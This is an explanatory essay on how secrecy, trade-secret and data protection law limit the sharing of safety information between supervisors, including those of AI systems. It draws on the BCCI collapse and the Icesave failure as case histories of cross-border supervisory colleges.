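# Confidentiality rules that stop supervisors from sharing safety information

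## What supervisors know and why they may not share it

A supervisor is a public authority that oversees firms or their products and can demand information from the firms. Financial regulators supervise banks, medicines agencies supervise drug makers, and market surveillance authorities check products on sale, which in the European Union now include AI systems. Supervisors learn about problems that outsiders cannot see, such as a bank's hidden losses or liver damage caused by a drug. Often another supervisor needs the same information, because the firm operates in several countries or because several authorities share responsibility for one product. Confidentiality rules determine whether that supervisor can have it. These rules are the statutes, contracts and settled practices that restrict what an authority may pass on.

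The problem became prominent in banking with the collapse of the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) in 1991. It takes a new form with AI, because a single model can be part of both a bank's credit software and a hospital's triage tool, and bank and hospital supervisors have never had much reason to talk to each other.

### How supervisors obtain information

Supervisors learn much of what they know from reports that firms must file by law, either on a schedule or after something goes wrong. They can also seek out information themselves. The EU directive on investment firms that the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted in *Baumeister* (2018) gave financial authorities the right to see any document in any form, demand information from any person and summon people for questioning. Suarez and Haie (2025) note in *How to Keep Trade Secrets Secret When Regulators Expect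 AI Transparency* that recent AI and data laws let authorities obtain even source code.

Other information comes through voluntary agreements. Safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced AI models, usually have no power to compel anyone, so they get access to a model only on terms negotiated with its developer. A safety institute is therefore not strictly a supervisor, though it may know more about a model's dangers than any supervisor does.

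Supervisors learn two kinds of information, which the law treats differently in practice. Incident information concerns a harm, failure or near miss that has happened. Capability information concerns what an AI model can do, including dangerous things that nobody has yet used it for. An incident report usually contains details about people, such as a patient or an account holder. One report may mean little, since anything used widely enough goes wrong sometimes, but it becomes useful when counted with others. A capability finding can be decisive on its own, since one well-run test in which a model breaks into a hospital network is enough to show that it can. But the same result may show a rival how good the model is, and an attacker what to try. So data protection law mostly obstructs the exchange of incident information, while trade secrecy and official classification mostly obstruct the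 exchange of capability information.

### What pooling adds

Suppose five supervisors in five countries oversee the same model of machine. Each expects two reports of a particular fault per year by chance, and this year each receives four. Should any of them worry?

If chance reports arrive independently and at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of exactly k reports is e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!, where λ is the expected number. With λ = 2, the probabilities of zero, one, two and three reports are 13.5%, 27.1%, 27.1% and 18.0%, which leaves about 14% for four or more. A supervisor that raised the alarm at four reports would therefore be wrong about one year in seven when the machine was fine. If five supervisors each applied that rule separately, at least one would raise a false alarm in more than half of all years, so it is reasonable for each of them to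 wait.

Together the supervisors hold 20 reports. If only 10 are expected, the chance of 20 or more is about 0.3%. The ratio is still two to one, but random variation matters less in a larger count. A single supervisor would need seven or eight reports to have evidence about as strong.

The result rests on three assumptions. The reports must be independent, so that two authorities have not both logged the same accident and a newspaper story has not prompted a burst of complaints. They must concern the same product. And the supervisors must know the background rate. Modest errors do a lot of damage:

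| Situation | Expected by chance | Observed | Chance of that many or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| One supervisor alone | 2 | 4 | 14% |
| Five supervisors, pooled | 10 | 20 | 0.3% |
| Pooled, but five of the reports are duplicates | 10 | 15 | 8% |
| Pooled, but the true background is three each | 15 | 20 | 12% |

Supervisors who screen a thousand faultless products in this way should also expect about three alarms as strong as this one. A pooled signal is a reason to investigate, but it falls well short of proof. Supervisors have to exchange dates, places and version numbers to rule out duplicates and confirm that the product is the same. Confidentiality law lets them share totals more readily than these details.

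### The legal barriers

Professional secrecy is a legal duty on a supervisor's staff not to disclose what they learn at work. *Directive 2013/36/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013) applies this duty to everyone who works or has worked for a bank supervisor in the EU, and to the supervisor's outside auditors and experts. They may disclose confidential information only in a summary or aggregate form that does not identify any individual bank, except in cases covered by criminal law or by the exceptions listed in the directive.

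The British equivalent is section 348 of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*. It bars the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Bank of England and their staff from disclosing confidential information without the consent of the person who supplied it and, if different, the person it concerns. Information a firm volunteered gets the same protection as information it had to hand over. The ban also covers anyone who later obtains the information from them, directly or indirectly. Under section 352 of the Act, the maximum penalty is two years in prison, and the FCA has cited the risk of a criminal offence when refusing a freedom of information request.

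Secrecy of this kind does not necessarily cover a supervisor's whole file. Ewald Baumeister had lost money in Phoenix, a German investment firm that turned out to be a Ponzi scheme, and asked the German financial supervisor for its audit reports and correspondence on the firm. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that information in such a file is confidential only if it is not public and if disclosure would be likely to harm the firm, a third party or the system of supervision. Business secrets normally lose their protection after five years. This limit does not apply to a supervisor's own methods and strategy. Member states may still protect the entire file.

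Trade-secret law protects commercially valuable information that a firm keeps secret. In the United States, the Trade Secrets Act, 18 U.S.C. 1905 (*Disclosure of confidential information generally*, 2021), applies to federal officials in every field. An official who discloses a firm's trade secrets, processes, operations or confidential statistics "to any extent not authorized by law" faces a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, and loses their job. The official commits no crime if another law authorises the disclosure, so disputes under the Act are often about whether such authority exists.

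The EU's trade secrets law restricts supervisors less than people sometimes suggest. *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) defines a trade secret as information that is not generally known or readily accessible in the relevant circles, has commercial value because it is secret, and has been the subject of reasonable steps to keep it secret. The preamble adds that information may have commercial value where its unlawful disclosure would harm the holder's business interests, so even an unflattering list of a product's faults might qualify. But *Trade Secret Protection in the European Union* (Dubey, 2026) describes the directive as harmonising a definition and a set of civil remedies. The directive treats any disclosure that EU or national law requires or allows as lawful, and it leaves authorities' existing confidentiality duties unchanged. A European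 supervisor that declines to share a trade secret therefore needs to point to some other rule, usually its own professional secrecy.

Data protection law applies only to information about identifiable people, which incident reports often contain. The EU's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, restricts the purposes for which such data may be reused and requires anyone reusing it to use no more than necessary. It also limits transfers outside the EU. *Transfers of personal data to third countries or international organisations*, by the law firm Hannes Snellman, explains that an authority may send personal data abroad freely if the European Commission has decided that the destination protects it adequately. Otherwise, the authority generally needs safeguards, such as a binding legal instrument between the two authorities. A non-binding arrangement can also serve, but only if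 it gives individuals enforceable rights and a data protection authority approves it. There are exceptions for specific situations, but a foreign supervisor's order to hand over the data is not enough by itself.

A supervisor can avoid much of this by removing names and other identifying details, though another supervisor may need those details to spot a duplicate. The law is also being revised. On 21 October 2026, the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' position on simplifying data protection rules. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that the Council wants to keep the existing definition of personal data, so the GDPR would cover roughly the same information as it does now.

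Contracts and official classification can also prevent sharing, even without a secrecy statute. A safety institute that signs a confidentiality agreement in return for access to a model promises the developer not to pass on what it finds, and *Directive (EU) 2016/943* makes it unlawful to disclose a trade secret in breach of such an agreement. If the contract is the only obstacle, the developer can remove it by consenting in writing. Governments classify information to protect national security, and restrict it to people with clearance and a need to know. The developer's consent does not lift a classification, which is one reason why the EU AI Act's *Article 78* lists classified information separately from trade secrets.

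### Gateways, originator consent and purpose limitation

Few secrecy laws are absolute. A legal gateway is a provision that permits disclosure to named recipients for named purposes despite a secrecy duty. The British tax authority, HMRC, tells its staff that a gateway must come from legislation. A memorandum of understanding between two agencies can set out who sends what to whom, but it does not authorise disclosure. HMRC alone shares information through more than 250 gateways, each with its own terms, according to its *Confidentiality and disclosure of information by HM Revenue and Customs*.

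A gateway names who may receive confidential information, so it favours the authorities its drafters had in mind. *Directive 2013/36/EU*, as it stood at the end of 2020, let bank supervisors exchange confidential information with one another and with other listed bodies, including insurance and market supervisors, central banks, auditors and liquidators. The list included no medicines or product-safety authority. A bank supervisor that discovered a dangerous software fault would have found it far easier to tell a liquidator than the authority responsible for the same software in hospitals.

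Originator consent is the rule that a recipient may pass information on only if the authority that supplied it agrees. Under the same directive, a French supervisor needs the German supervisor's express agreement before sending information from Germany to an American supervisor, and may have to share it only for the purposes that the German supervisor approved. The rule reassures the German supervisor, which might otherwise share nothing. But it also means that a warning needs new permission each time it is passed on, and an authority further along may never learn that there is information to request.

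Purpose limitation is the rule that information collected for one purpose may not be used for an incompatible one. The GDPR states it in roughly that form, which leaves room for argument about what is compatible. The banking directive is stricter and lets supervisors use the confidential information they receive only for checking and monitoring banks, imposing penalties, and certain appeals and court proceedings. An authority that has lawfully received information may therefore be unable to act on it outside the field for which it was supplied.

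### Forbidden, optional or never reported

People often blame secrecy law when a supervisor did not know something, and sometimes they are right. In those cases, another authority had the information and wanted to share it but had no legal basis for doing so. The remedy is then to change the law or get consent from whoever can give it.

In other cases a gateway existed and nobody used it. The law firm Allen & Overy reports in *Full disclosure* that the FCA regards its gateways as discretionary, so it may answer another authority's voluntary request but does not have to. Adding another gateway would not help in these cases. They need a duty to share, such as the one in the investment-firm directive behind *Baumeister*, which required national authorities to supply one another immediately with the information they needed for their duties, or perhaps just a member of staff who knows whom to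 call. British officials also have an incentive to stay silent, because they can go to prison for disclosing too much but commit no offence under the secrecy provisions by leaving a gateway unused.

Sometimes, also, no authority has the information. A developer may find a dangerous flaw in its own testing when no law requires it to report the flaw. Rules on exchange between authorities cannot help in that case, and only a reporting duty or a voluntary agreement would. All of these failures look the same from outside, and an official who says "we were not allowed to" may be describing any of them.

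### The case for secrecy

The main argument for secrecy is that supervision depends on it. In *Baumeister*, the Court of Justice of the European Union reasoned that confidential information would not flow smoothly unless firms and authorities could both trust that it would stay confidential. Supervisors can compel disclosure, but only of what they know to ask for, and a firm that expects publicity will volunteer nothing more. The argument is even stronger for safety institutes, because a developer can refuse to work with them.

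In banking, confidentiality also helps prevent runs. If depositors learn that a supervisor is worried about a bank, they may withdraw their money at once, and the withdrawals can cause a bank to fail even if it would have survived the original problem. For products and AI systems, the danger comes more from rivals, who can copy a design, and from attackers, who can exploit a weakness before anyone has fixed it.

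These are mostly arguments against telling the public. They are weaker against telling another supervisor with an equivalent duty of secrecy, which is why the EU's banking rules make that duty a condition of so many of their gateways. Still, a firm may have good reason to fear disclosure to another authority. Allen & Overy describe a firm that was appealing against a tax assessment when HMRC asked the FCA for confidential information about it. The FCA complied without consulting the firm, and then allowed HMRC to put the information before the tribunal. The tribunal found the information irrelevant and decided in the firm's favour, but the published decision mentioned it, and the firm suffered "permanent reputational damage". Everyone had acted lawfully, and the complaints commissioner who reviewed the case found that the FCA had no obligation to consult the firm.

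Shared information can also leak. Suarez and Haie, who advise companies, list security breaches, human error and poor protection inside authorities among the risks of handing over trade secrets. The risk grows with the number of recipients. If each had an independent 2% chance of leaking a document in a given year (an invented figure), five recipients would give about a 10% chance of at least one leak, and twenty would give about 33%. When supervisors share incident information, each new supervisor at least adds its own reports to the count. With capability information, a new supervisor may add only the ability to act on the warning, so the case for a short list of recipients is stronger, provided the list includes the authorities that can act on the danger.

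## BCCI and the first college of bank supervisors

When the Bank of England closed the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) on 5 July 1991, the bank had about a million depositors and some $16 billion on its books. British ministers called the fraud at BCCI the largest in banking history. Supervisors in half a dozen countries had dealt with BCCI for years, and several of them had been meeting to discuss it since 1988.

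Two inquiries tried to explain why supervisors took so long to act. Lord Justice Bingham, an English appeal judge, examined British supervision of BCCI for the Chancellor of the Exchequer and the Governor of the Bank of England, and the government published his report in October 1992. In the United States, Senators John Kerry and Hank Brown investigated BCCI for a Senate subcommittee. Their report's chapter on supervision, *The Regulators* (1992), is much harsher about the Bank of England than Bingham's report.

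### A bank with no effective home supervisor

Agha Hasan Abedi, a Pakistani banker, started BCCI in Luxembourg in 1972. By the end of 1975, the group had a Luxembourg holding company with two main banks under it, BCCI SA in Luxembourg and BCCI Overseas in the Cayman Islands, according to the chronology in *Three Rivers District Council v. Bank of England* (2001), a House of Lords ruling in a case that depositors brought after the collapse. Abedi and his senior managers ran the group from London.

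Treasury minister Anthony Nelson described BCCI's size in a Commons debate on 6 November 1992 (Hansard, 1992). BCCI SA had 47 branches in 13 countries, BCCI Overseas had 63 branches in 28 countries, and other subsidiaries and affiliates had 255 offices in 28 countries, for a total of 365. The group did little of its business in Luxembourg or the Cayman Islands.

The home supervisor, in the country where a bank has its head office, shared the work of bank supervision with host supervisors, in the countries where the bank has branches or subsidiaries. The home supervisor was meant to watch the whole group. Luxembourg could not do this for BCCI because 98% of the group's activities lay outside its jurisdiction and it had no right to the group's records in London. Kerry and Brown write that the Cayman authorities did not supervise the banks they licensed. The Bank of England treated BCCI as a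 foreign bank and relied on Luxembourg's assurances. The Banking Act 1979 allowed this for a bank whose principal place of business was abroad, but BCCI SA's was already in Britain when the Bank of England licensed it in June 1980.

Split supervision makes it easier for a dishonest bank to hide problems. John Heimann, a former US Comptroller of the Currency, told the Senate that some Americans who owned both state and national banks used to move assets between them to improve their examination results. If a bad loan is moved out of the first bank before its examiners arrive, they don't see it. Consolidated supervision, in which one authority examines the whole group's accounts together, prevents this because the authority can see the loan whichever bank holds it. BCCI made consolidated supervision even harder by dividing its audit between two firms until 1987.

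BCCI also secretly owned an American bank. In 1981 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, allowed Credit and Commerce American Holdings (CCAH) to take over a Washington banking group, later renamed First American. CCAH's shareholders and lawyers had assured the Federal Reserve that BCCI was neither financing nor directing the purchase. But BCCI controlled CCAH through nominees, people who held the shares in their own names for BCCI, and had lent heavily against those shares. Anyone who saw the loan files would have had good reason to suspect that BCCI controlled the company.

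### How the college worked

Luxembourg first tried to hand BCCI over to the Bank of England, suggesting in 1985 that it make BCCI set up a separate British company, which would have made the Bank of England the lead supervisor. The Bank of England discouraged the idea. "You become lead regulator of an organisation you believe you can regulate," Brian Quinn, one of its executive directors, later told MPs. In December 1985 its examiners spent a week at BCCI's London offices, and an official wrote afterwards that the real head office was there and that the Bank of England was effectively BCCI's prime supervisor. The same official proposed offering BCCI a British charter if it moved its central staff out of that office.

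Luxembourg then pressed for a college of supervisors, a standing group of the authorities that supervise parts of the same cross-border firm. It relied on the Basle Concordat, which the main industrial countries had adopted in 1975 and revised in 1983 as guidelines for dividing the supervision of international banks. The first members were the United Kingdom, Luxembourg, Spain and Switzerland. A Treasury answer in Hansard (1991) dates the first meeting to May 1988. Kerry and Brown put it in April and a Hong Kong paper in July, but Hong Kong joined only in July 1989, so its date is probably the least reliable. According to the Treasury, the college was easier to run because one firm, Price Waterhouse, had taken over the audit of the whole group in 1987 and could describe all of it.

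The college's members met twice a year and heard from BCCI's managers and auditors, which gave them a picture of the group's lending that none could have put together alone. But the Concordat was only guidance, so the college gave its members no new powers over BCCI and did not exempt them from their own secrecy laws. The college also had no leader who could demand changes on behalf of the rest.

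At the first meeting, in Luxembourg, the supervisors discussed BCCI's large loans, including those to CCAH's shareholders. Bingham found that they did not examine the loans in detail or ask for a timetable for reducing them. They also talked about inviting Hong Kong, the Cayman Islands and perhaps the United States. Swaleh Naqvi, one of BCCI's top managers, objected that such a large college would be unmanageable. Hong Kong joined anyway, and the Cayman supervisor was attending by June 1990, but the Federal Reserve did not join. It had the most reason to care about the CCAH loans, but it did not get solid evidence of them until December 1990, more than two and a half years after the college first discussed them. However, BCCI's managers might have said less with an American official present.

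In the spring of 1989, Price Waterhouse told the college that some of BCCI's largest borrowers were not paying interest and that customers had drawn money without prior approval from the bank's central credit committee. No secrecy rule prevented this warning. Neither the Bank of England nor the Luxembourg supervisor asked BCCI to take any specific action in response, and the auditors signed the accounts again.

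### What the auditor told the Bank of England

Early in 1990, Price Waterhouse told the Bank of England that senior managers had given it false information and that there was fraud at BCCI. On 18 April it reported that some transactions were "false and deceitful" and that it could not yet tell how far the fraud went. It also told BCCI's board that it could not sign the 1989 accounts.

The Bank of England could close BCCI or help to save it. Abu Dhabi's government and ruling family, who were large shareholders and depositors, agreed to take control, put in $1.2 billion and cover the losses. The Bank of England and the Luxembourg supervisor both knew that the auditor, Price Waterhouse, had doubts, but they let BCCI carry on. Price Waterhouse signed the accounts before the end of April. BCCI moved its headquarters and records to Abu Dhabi with the Bank of England's approval, while depositors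 knew nothing of the fraud.

In early June, Luxembourg told BCCI to leave within 12 to 15 months. The college discussed the ultimatum and the group's finances on 19 June, when the Cayman supervisor said that BCCI Overseas would have to leave the Cayman Islands if BCCI SA left Luxembourg. So the college knew by then that BCCI was in serious trouble, though the House of Lords chronology does not show how much of the April report each member had seen. In October Price Waterhouse called for an urgent investigation into how much support the group needed, and in December it realised how much of the damage management fraud had caused.

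The Bank of England waited until 4 March 1991 to commission a formal investigation under section 41 of the Banking Act 1987. Price Waterhouse's report, delivered on 24 June, gave a comprehensive account of the frauds, and four days later the Bank of England decided to close BCCI.

On 22 October 1992, the Chancellor told Parliament that, in Bingham's view, the June report should not have surprised the Bank of England (Hansard, 1992). Bingham blamed Price Waterhouse for not setting out the fraud more plainly as it emerged, and the Abu Dhabi shareholders for not disclosing all they knew. But he also thought the Bank should have seen the significance of the messages it did receive and followed up its leads more vigorously.

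### What the Federal Reserve could not get

American agencies had their own evidence that BCCI controlled First American. Kerry and Brown traced what happened to it:

| When | Who had the evidence | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1985–86 | The CIA, which told the Treasury | The Treasury did not tell the Federal Reserve |
| September 1988 | Customs agents, who had taped a BCCI officer describing the secret ownership | The Federal Reserve obtained the tape in December 1990, six months after it had become public at a trial |
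| February 1989 | Tax investigators | They briefed the Federal Reserve, which found no irregularities a week later |
| May 1989 | The CIA, which told at least six other agencies | Nobody told the Federal Reserve |
| December 1989 | A Bank of England official | The official told the Federal Reserve informally that some First American shareholders had loans from BCCI |
| February 1990 | Prosecutors in Tampa, who held a report by the tax investigators | They refused to hand it over and gave no legal reason |
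| Spring 1990 | The Bank of England | It withheld the scale of the lending, $850 million against CCAH's shares |
| November 1990 | The Manhattan District Attorney | He told the Federal Reserve, which opened a formal investigation on 3 January 1991 |

After the informal tip in December 1989, the Federal Reserve asked CCAH's lawyer about the loans. BCCI replied that the information was confidential and that it needed the shareholders' permission to release it. Several of those shareholders were BCCI's own nominees, who needed the information to stay secret.

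The Federal Reserve then turned to the Bank of England. According to Kerry and Brown, the Bank replied that it was having difficulty obtaining the information but would keep investigating. Another account attributes nearly the same reply to the Luxembourg supervisor, so it is unclear which of them gave it. Kerry and Brown did find that the Bank of England withheld important information despite the Federal Reserve's requests, and that this delayed a full American investigation by about eight months.

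In the end the Federal Reserve got the evidence from BCCI itself, without any change in the law. A source had told the District Attorney about an October 1990 audit report on the CCAH loans. Price Waterhouse at first refused to let the Federal Reserve see it, but BCCI agreed, and a senior examiner read it in BCCI's London office on 10 December.

### Secrecy law or reluctance

Some of the failures clearly had legal causes. Luxembourg had no right to BCCI's records in London, and British confidentiality law made it hard for any foreign supervisor to examine BCCI's business there. Swiss secrecy law prevented even Price Waterhouse from seeing customer accounts at a Swiss affiliate. After the closure, secrecy laws in Luxembourg and France still held up the Federal Reserve, and Price Waterhouse's British partnership cited British law when it refused a Senate subpoena. The Financial Transparency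 Coalition's *TJN's Prem Sikka has blasted open the BCCI case* recounts how the accounting scholar Prem Sikka requested Price Waterhouse's report to the Bank of England, known as Sandstorm, in 2006. The government released most of it to the public only in September 2011.

Other failures had little to do with secrecy. The American agencies that left out the Federal Reserve seem mostly to have been careless, and the Federal Reserve neglected some of what it did receive. Bingham found that the Bank of England did not properly pursue warnings from the police and the intelligence service MI6. In the November debate in Hansard, MPs quoted his finding that the Bank showed a "marked lack of curiosity" about BCCI's drug-money case in Tampa. He also believed that the Bank had misread its own powers. The Independent quoted his finding that its internal legal advice on whether it could revoke BCCI's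 licence after that case was wrong, and that it generally exaggerated the conditions it had to meet before acting.

The Bank of England's silence towards the Federal Reserve in 1990 is harder to classify. British secrecy law did apply to what it knew about BCCI, but one of its officials had already told the Federal Reserve about the shareholder loans in December 1989, so the law is unlikely to fully explain its silence a few months later. By then the Bank of England was committed to a rescue that depended on depositors not panicking. Its Governor told MPs that a hint of official doubt "would be the kiss of death to the future of a bank". Telling other supervisors but not the public, the usual answer to this worry, might not have worked here, because the Federal Reserve would probably have moved against BCCI at once, as it did in January 1991. The Bank of England therefore had a real reason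 for keeping quiet, which was to protect its rescue plan, but the cost fell on people who went on depositing money.

Kerry and Brown call this a cover-up, though an inadvertent one. Bingham found no bad faith, conspiracy or cover-up. He heard more than 200 witnesses and had the Bank of England's cooperation, but the House of Lords pointed out that he could not compel anyone to testify and that he took evidence in private. The senators could issue subpoenas, but could not enforce them against Price Waterhouse in Britain, and the Bank of England complained that they had never asked it for evidence. BCCI's liquidators later sued the Bank of England and abandoned the case in November 2005. According to a Bank of England press release (2006), the judge completely exonerated the Bank and its staff. Bingham's report is therefore the better source on motive. But it was about British supervision,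 and he did not set out to judge how overseas authorities had done their jobs, so the Senate's work is the main source on the American side.

### What the reforms changed

The United States acted first, with the Foreign Bank Supervision Enhancement Act of 1991. The Act bars a foreign bank from entering the country unless a home supervisor oversees the whole group and the bank agrees to give American supervisors any information they want about it. American supervisors can then get information from the bank itself when secrecy duties stop foreign supervisors from sharing it. The Act does not help when the information is held by someone outside the Federal Reserve's reach, such as a foreign bank with no American business.

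The Basle Committee, the group of bank supervisors behind the Concordat, took a similar approach internationally. The Basle Committee's *Minimum Standards for the Supervision of International Banking Groups* (1992) turned parts of the Concordat into four standards that its members expected of one another:

- A home supervisor capable of consolidated supervision should oversee every international bank.
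- Both the home and the host supervisor should consent before a bank opens abroad.
- Home supervisors should have the right to gather information from their banks' foreign offices.
- A host supervisor that finds any of these standards unmet may restrict the bank or keep it out.

BCCI would have failed the first standard, since Luxembourg could not see most of the group, and the third would have given Luxembourg access to the London records. But these standards mainly concern what supervisors can get from banks. The Basle Committee decided that sharing between supervisors would have to remain largely case by case. It had issued practical guidance on such sharing in April 1990, the month of Price Waterhouse's report on fraud at BCCI. Now it added only a commitment to cooperate on a "best-efforts basis", particularly over documented allegations of fraud. None of this overrode national secrecy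 law. A law review article, *Basle Committee minimum standards* (1992), concluded that the standards had gaps and did not significantly improve the regulation of international banks. By October 1996 the Basle Committee (1996) and a group of offshore supervisors had found enough problems in applying the standards to make 29 further recommendations.

The European Union changed the law in June 1995 with Directive 95/26/EC, often called the post-BCCI directive. It covered banks, insurers, investment firms and investment funds. Supervisors now had to refuse a licence if a firm's close links with other companies or people, or the non-EU laws governing those companies or people, would prevent effective supervision. A bank also had to have its head office in the same member state as its registered office, so a bank registered in Luxembourg could no longer be run from London.

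The directive also widened the legal gateways for sharing confidential information. Member states could, but did not have to, allow supervisors to exchange it with the authorities that oversee liquidators and auditors, and with those that investigate breaches of company law. The recipients had to keep it secret, and information from another member state could be disclosed only with the consent of the authority that had supplied it. Current EU banking law keeps much of this design.

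In BCCI's time, British auditors had only professional guidance on when to approach the Bank of England. Bingham recorded that BCCI's auditors had once entered the Bank separately in case their client saw them. His main proposal on auditors was a statutory duty to report. Britain introduced one for bank auditors in 1994, and the directive then required one across the EU. Auditors must promptly tell the supervisor if they learn of anything that may seriously breach the rules on a firm's authorisation or business, threaten the firm's survival, or lead them to qualify the accounts or refuse to certify them. Auditors who report in good faith do not breach any duty of confidentiality and cannot be held liable.

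Requiring auditors to report to the supervisor might have produced an earlier and plainer warning about BCCI, but the duty doesn't require the supervisor to pass the warning on. Under the new rules, the Bank of England could still have kept the April 1990 report from the Federal Reserve.

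## Supervisory colleges after the 2008 financial crisis

By 2008, European banking law relied heavily on a bank's home supervisor, the one in the country that licensed it. A bank licensed in one country of the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) could open branches in all the others without a new licence, and supervisors in those host countries had to trust the home supervisor's work. The Icelandic bank Landsbanki used this right to collect savings online in Britain and the Netherlands under the brand name Icesave. When it collapsed in October 2008, more than 128,000 Dutch savers had almost €1.7 billion in Icesave accounts.

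Unlike BCCI, Landsbanki had a home supervisor that could see the whole group, and British and Dutch supervisors asked that supervisor directly about the bank. Its answers are unusually well documented. Iceland's parliament set up a Special Investigation Commission and lifted all bank secrecy laws for it, according to Benediktsdottir (2017), an economist who sat on the commission. The Dutch finance ministry commissioned a report from two law professors, *De bevoegdheden van De Nederlandsche Bank inzake Icesave* (de Moor-van Vugt and du Perron, 2009).

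### What Iceland told the British and the Dutch

Landsbanki launched Icesave in London in October 2006 and in Amsterdam on 29 May 2008. It used branches, which are legally part of the bank, rather than subsidiaries, which are separate companies. According to the Special Investigation Commission's *Deposits in Financial Institutions in Branches Abroad* (2010), Landsbanki preferred a branch in London because money could move freely from a branch to the rest of the group, while British limits on large exposures would have restricted how much a subsidiary could lend to its parent.

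The choice made Iceland's Financial Supervisory Authority (FME) the main supervisor and Iceland's guarantee fund responsible for roughly the first €20,000 of each saver's deposits. Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) and the Dutch central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), had much weaker powers, mainly over the branches' liquidity, or their ability to find enough cash to meet withdrawals.

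Bad press about Icelandic banks set off a run on Landsbanki's London branch in early 2008, and savers withdrew nearly £1 billion, about a fifth of its Icesave deposits. The branch survived, and in May the FSA took back control of the branch's liquidity, which it had left to FME. In July the FSA asked Landsbanki to move Icesave into a British subsidiary by the end of the year and to keep the deposits below £5 billion until then.

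FME agreed that the accounts should move to the subsidiary. Iceland would have benefited, since Britain's guarantee scheme would have become responsible for the deposits. The FSA also wanted Landsbanki to put enough sound assets into the subsidiary to match the deposits. Landsbanki instead wanted a temporary exemption from the exposure limits, so that the subsidiary could keep lending the savers' money to its parent. FME wrote to the FSA twice in August to support the exemption. The FSA refused it on 27 August because of Landsbanki's liquidity position.

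The minutes, letters and testimony that the commission collected show that Icelanders were more worried in private than they were with foreign authorities:

| 2008 | Among Icelanders | To foreign authorities |
|---|---|---|
| March | A Landsbanki chief executive put the likelihood of the Icelandic banks getting through at "very, very little" | The central bank's chairman told the Bank of England that the banks' situation was "pretty good" |
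| July and August | A central bank official warned that the treasury could not take on the deposit guarantees without risking bankruptcy | FME told DNB that Landsbanki's business was "healthy" |
| September | FME's chairman wrote to the prime minister that moving the accounts would cause Landsbanki liquidity difficulties | FME's chairman told the British Chancellor that the banks had passed rigorous stress tests |

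This doesn't prove that anybody lied. The Bank of England meeting took place four weeks before the chief executive's remark, which he made to the central bank, not FME. A bank can also pass a capital stress test and still run out of cash. But FME's director general attended the July meeting where the central bank official gave his warning. Later that month another official suggested reminding the FSA that the transfer was under way and would make any weakness in the guarantee fund immaterial. The director general replied that the FSA also had reason to worry about the period before the transfer.

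The Dutch had worried about Landsbanki before Icesave opened in Amsterdam. Landsbanki had applied to join the Dutch guarantee scheme, which would top up the Icelandic cover to the Dutch level. On 16 May a senior employee of the Dutch central bank (DNB) emailed colleagues to warn them about the risk to the scheme. They concluded that they could not refuse the application and decided to exchange more information with the Icelandic supervisor (FME) and the British one (FSA).

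DNB asked FME for a meeting on 3 July. Holidays at FME delayed it until 14 August, by which time Icesave had about 85,000 Dutch accounts holding €1 billion. According to DNB's record of the meeting, FME saw no problem in the banks' explosive growth and thought they could grow further. When DNB pointed to the high price of insurance against a Landsbanki default, FME replied that the market for this insurance was too thin to give a reliable price. DNB said it intended to stop Icesave from taking new deposits. FME emailed the next day that it knew of nothing to justify this, and that Landsbanki had strong capital and did well in stress tests.

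DNB's president, Nout Wellink, pressed FME again on 2 September. FME's director general later testified that they had agreed to find ways to "put the brakes on" Icesave's growth. Landsbanki stopped advertising, but its Dutch deposits grew from €1.4 billion at the start of September to almost €1.7 billion at the end. The London and Amsterdam branches stopped operating on 6 October.

### Permission to share was not enough

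Secrecy law did not prevent FME from giving a franker answer. De Moor-van Vugt and du Perron explain that Dutch law exempts exchanges with other supervisors from its secrecy duty. The European banking rules that this law implements also applied to Iceland. DNB and the FSA exchanged confidential information about Landsbanki that summer. Some of the most worrying facts were already public. In July, The Times had reported that Iceland's guarantee fund held £88 million to cover deposits of £13.6 billion.

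Secrecy law stopped DNB from warning savers, though the two professors thought that a warning would almost certainly have caused a run. The law also limited their inquiry. They could read DNB's file only at its offices, without making copies, and they could not see what the FSA had told DNB. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Minister van Financiën* (2009) records that the finance minister justified the professors' report's "exceptional degree of openness" (in translation) when he sent it to parliament.

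It is harder to establish whether FME withheld what it knew or did not know enough. The professors concluded that the serious problems of Iceland's banks must have been clear in Iceland by the summer, and that FME did not share those concerns. They did not conclude that FME knew Landsbanki was beyond saving. Two FME officials told Iceland's Special Investigation Commission that the reassuring email had relied on the bank's half-year results, the information they had at the time. The commission thought that FME should have found out more, and called its failure to investigate the bank's activities "inexcusable". This seems the more important criticism, because permission to share information is of little use if the home supervisor has not gathered it.

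The host supervisors also responded differently to similar worries. The FSA threatened to use its legal powers, while DNB relied on persuasion. DNB believed that it could consider only the branch's own liquidity, which met the formal requirements until the day Landsbanki failed. The professors found this too cautious. They thought DNB could have ordered Landsbanki to stop taking deposits in Amsterdam once it was clear that FME would not act. However, they accepted that the law was debatable and that news of an order might have caused a run.

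According to DutchNews' *Central bank, financial sector under fire in economic crisis report* (2010), a Dutch parliamentary inquiry found that De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB) could have set stricter conditions when Landsbanki entered the market. The professors, by contrast, had concluded that European law gave DNB no such power. In its reply to their report, DNB accepted their main conclusion, which blamed the conduct of Landsbanki and FME and the weaknesses of a system that relied on the home supervisor.

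### How a college works now

Supervisory colleges like the one supervisors had created for BCCI in 1988 became a standard part of international banking supervision after 2008. The Basel Committee issued good practice principles for colleges in October 2010 and replaced them with *Principles for effective supervisory colleges* in 2014. The principles are guidelines, like the old Concordat, but in the EU the 2013 Capital Requirements Directive makes colleges a legal requirement.

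The consolidating supervisor, which oversees the group as a whole, sets up and chairs the college. For the largest euro-area banks, this is the European Central Bank. Supervisors of the group's EU subsidiaries and host supervisors of its significant branches also take part. A host can ask for a branch to be classed as significant if, for example, the branch holds more than 2% of the country's deposits, has many clients, or could disrupt payments by closing. Icesave was probably too small to pass the 2% test in the Netherlands, so DNB would have needed another argument.

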